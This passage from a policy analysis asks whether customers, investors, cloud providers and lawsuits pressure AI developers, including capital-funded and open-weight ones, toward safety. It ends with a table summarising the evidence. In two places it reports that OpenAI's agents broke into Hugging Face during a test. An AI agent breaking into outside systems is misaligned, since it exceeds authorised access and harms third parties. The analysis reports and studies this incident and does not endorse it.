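A developer can also have a lot of influence abroad with very few foreign customers. According to 凤凰网, Chinese models account for 89% of what American companies spend on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone accounts for 61%. Much of that money probably goes to American hosts. American buyers can make demands of those hosts, but the hosts have little leverage over a developer that has already given them the model.

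### A developer with no sales

Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $1 billion that September and reportedly another $2 billion the following April, before it had a product. The founders said they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, partly to avoid commercial pressure. That plan also left the company without customers who might have pressed it on safety.

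A developer in this position may hope to sell to banks one day, but that gives it little reason to act now. If a safeguard will bring in $3.6 million a year once sales begin, as in the earlier example, the developer can wait until then to start paying the $2 million. A few practices have to start earlier. For example, a company that wants a SOC 2 Type 2 report for its first sale needs several months of records beforehand, and a developer can't easily reconstruct where its training data came from after it has trained the model.

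A developer with no customers can still be sued if its agents cause harm. Such harm can occur before any sale, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The risk of a lawsuit gives the developer some reason to contain its agents, but that reason is limited because it can't lose more than it owns.

Investors could supply some of the missing pressure by asking the questions that customers would otherwise ask. Trout is not optimistic about venture-backed start-ups, and lists overconfidence and the winner's curse among the problems of a young industry. The winner's curse arises when several people bid for something of uncertain value and the most optimistic bidder wins. An investor who worries about a catastrophe will probably offer less for a stake than one who doesn't, so the company may end up with owners who ask few questions.

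Safe Superintelligence also needs a great deal of computing power, and Google agreed in 2025 to supply it with Google's AI chips. A cloud provider can write safety conditions into such a contract and cut off a customer that breaks them. For a developer with no income, that would hurt at least as much as losing a sale hurts a software company. But the provider earns more when the developer trains more, which gives it a reason not to enforce the conditions. These contracts are also private, so it is hard to know whether providers use this power.

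### Whether strict buyers shrink a careless developer's market

Buyers might affect all these developers indirectly. If enough institutions insist on safeguards, careless developers could have a smaller market and less money for their next model. Strict rules could also have the opposite effect, by pushing users and staff towards tools that nobody has vetted.

Spending figures give the first claim a little support. According to Menlo, Anthropic takes 55% of what companies spend on access to models and OpenAI takes 31%. They also have the two best overall safety grades from the Future of Life Institute, though OpenAI is tied with Google DeepMind. But Google's share fell from 21% to 9% in a year despite that grade, and Menlo's explanation is that companies spend more on more capable models. A buyer that wanted only the best programming model could have made the same choices.

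Businesses' use of open models has grown quickly. The main open-weight providers that Databricks lists are Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai and DeepSeek poor grades and did not grade Moonshot. The growth suggests that strict buyers are not shrinking the market for developers with poor grades.

Price is probably the main reason companies are switching to open-weight models. EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* describes a survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which 59% of executives said AI spending was significantly above budget or expectations. Of the 259 who answered a question about their mix of models, 58% expected to use more open-weight ones. The chief executive of the software company DevRev told Gillin that open models do almost as well on its business tasks. These companies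 would have had good reason to switch even without any questionnaires.

These tools may still have been vetted. A company that uses an open model through Databricks can examine Databricks' security and sign a contract with it. The company's data could then be as safe as with a proprietary model, even if nobody has examined the model's original developer.

The evidence about staff is stronger. In a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, 78% of those who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. This shows how common the habit is but not its cause, because many of them worked for companies that had not yet offered an approved tool.

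Italy's privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked for about a month in 2023, which created something closer to an experiment. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing blocks rose significantly. A national ban differs from an employer's rule, and many people using these tools were presumably returning to ChatGPT rather than switching to something worse. But the study shows that people who rely on an AI tool will quickly look for a way round a ban.

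A ban can reduce risk even if some employees evade it. Suppose a bank blocks a chatbot that 3,000 employees use, and 300 of them keep using it on their own phones. The number of users has fallen by 90%. The bank is worse off only if each remaining user is, on average, more than ten times as risky as before, which is possible if the bank had been filtering and logging everything they typed. A good approved alternative would reduce the 300 further and is probably more useful than a stricter ban.

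### How much the evidence supports in each position

| Developer | Pressure that remains | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot company | Lawsuits and app stores | Good for changes that protect children and people in fake images, though regulators and the press were pushing too. Weak for insurers and for other dangers. |
| Group releasing open-weight models | Buyers' demands on hosts and adapters | Good that businesses use the models heavily and pay little for them. One clear case of a host changing its own copy, which left the original as it was. |
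| Foreign developer selling mainly at home | Regulators that control access to a market | One clear case, about privacy. Customers abroad have little influence if most sales are at home, and none if they reject the developer for its nationality. |
| Developer living on investment | Possible lawsuits, future customers, investors and cloud providers | Mostly reasoning from incentives. The Hugging Face break-in shows that a developer can do harm before it sells anything. |
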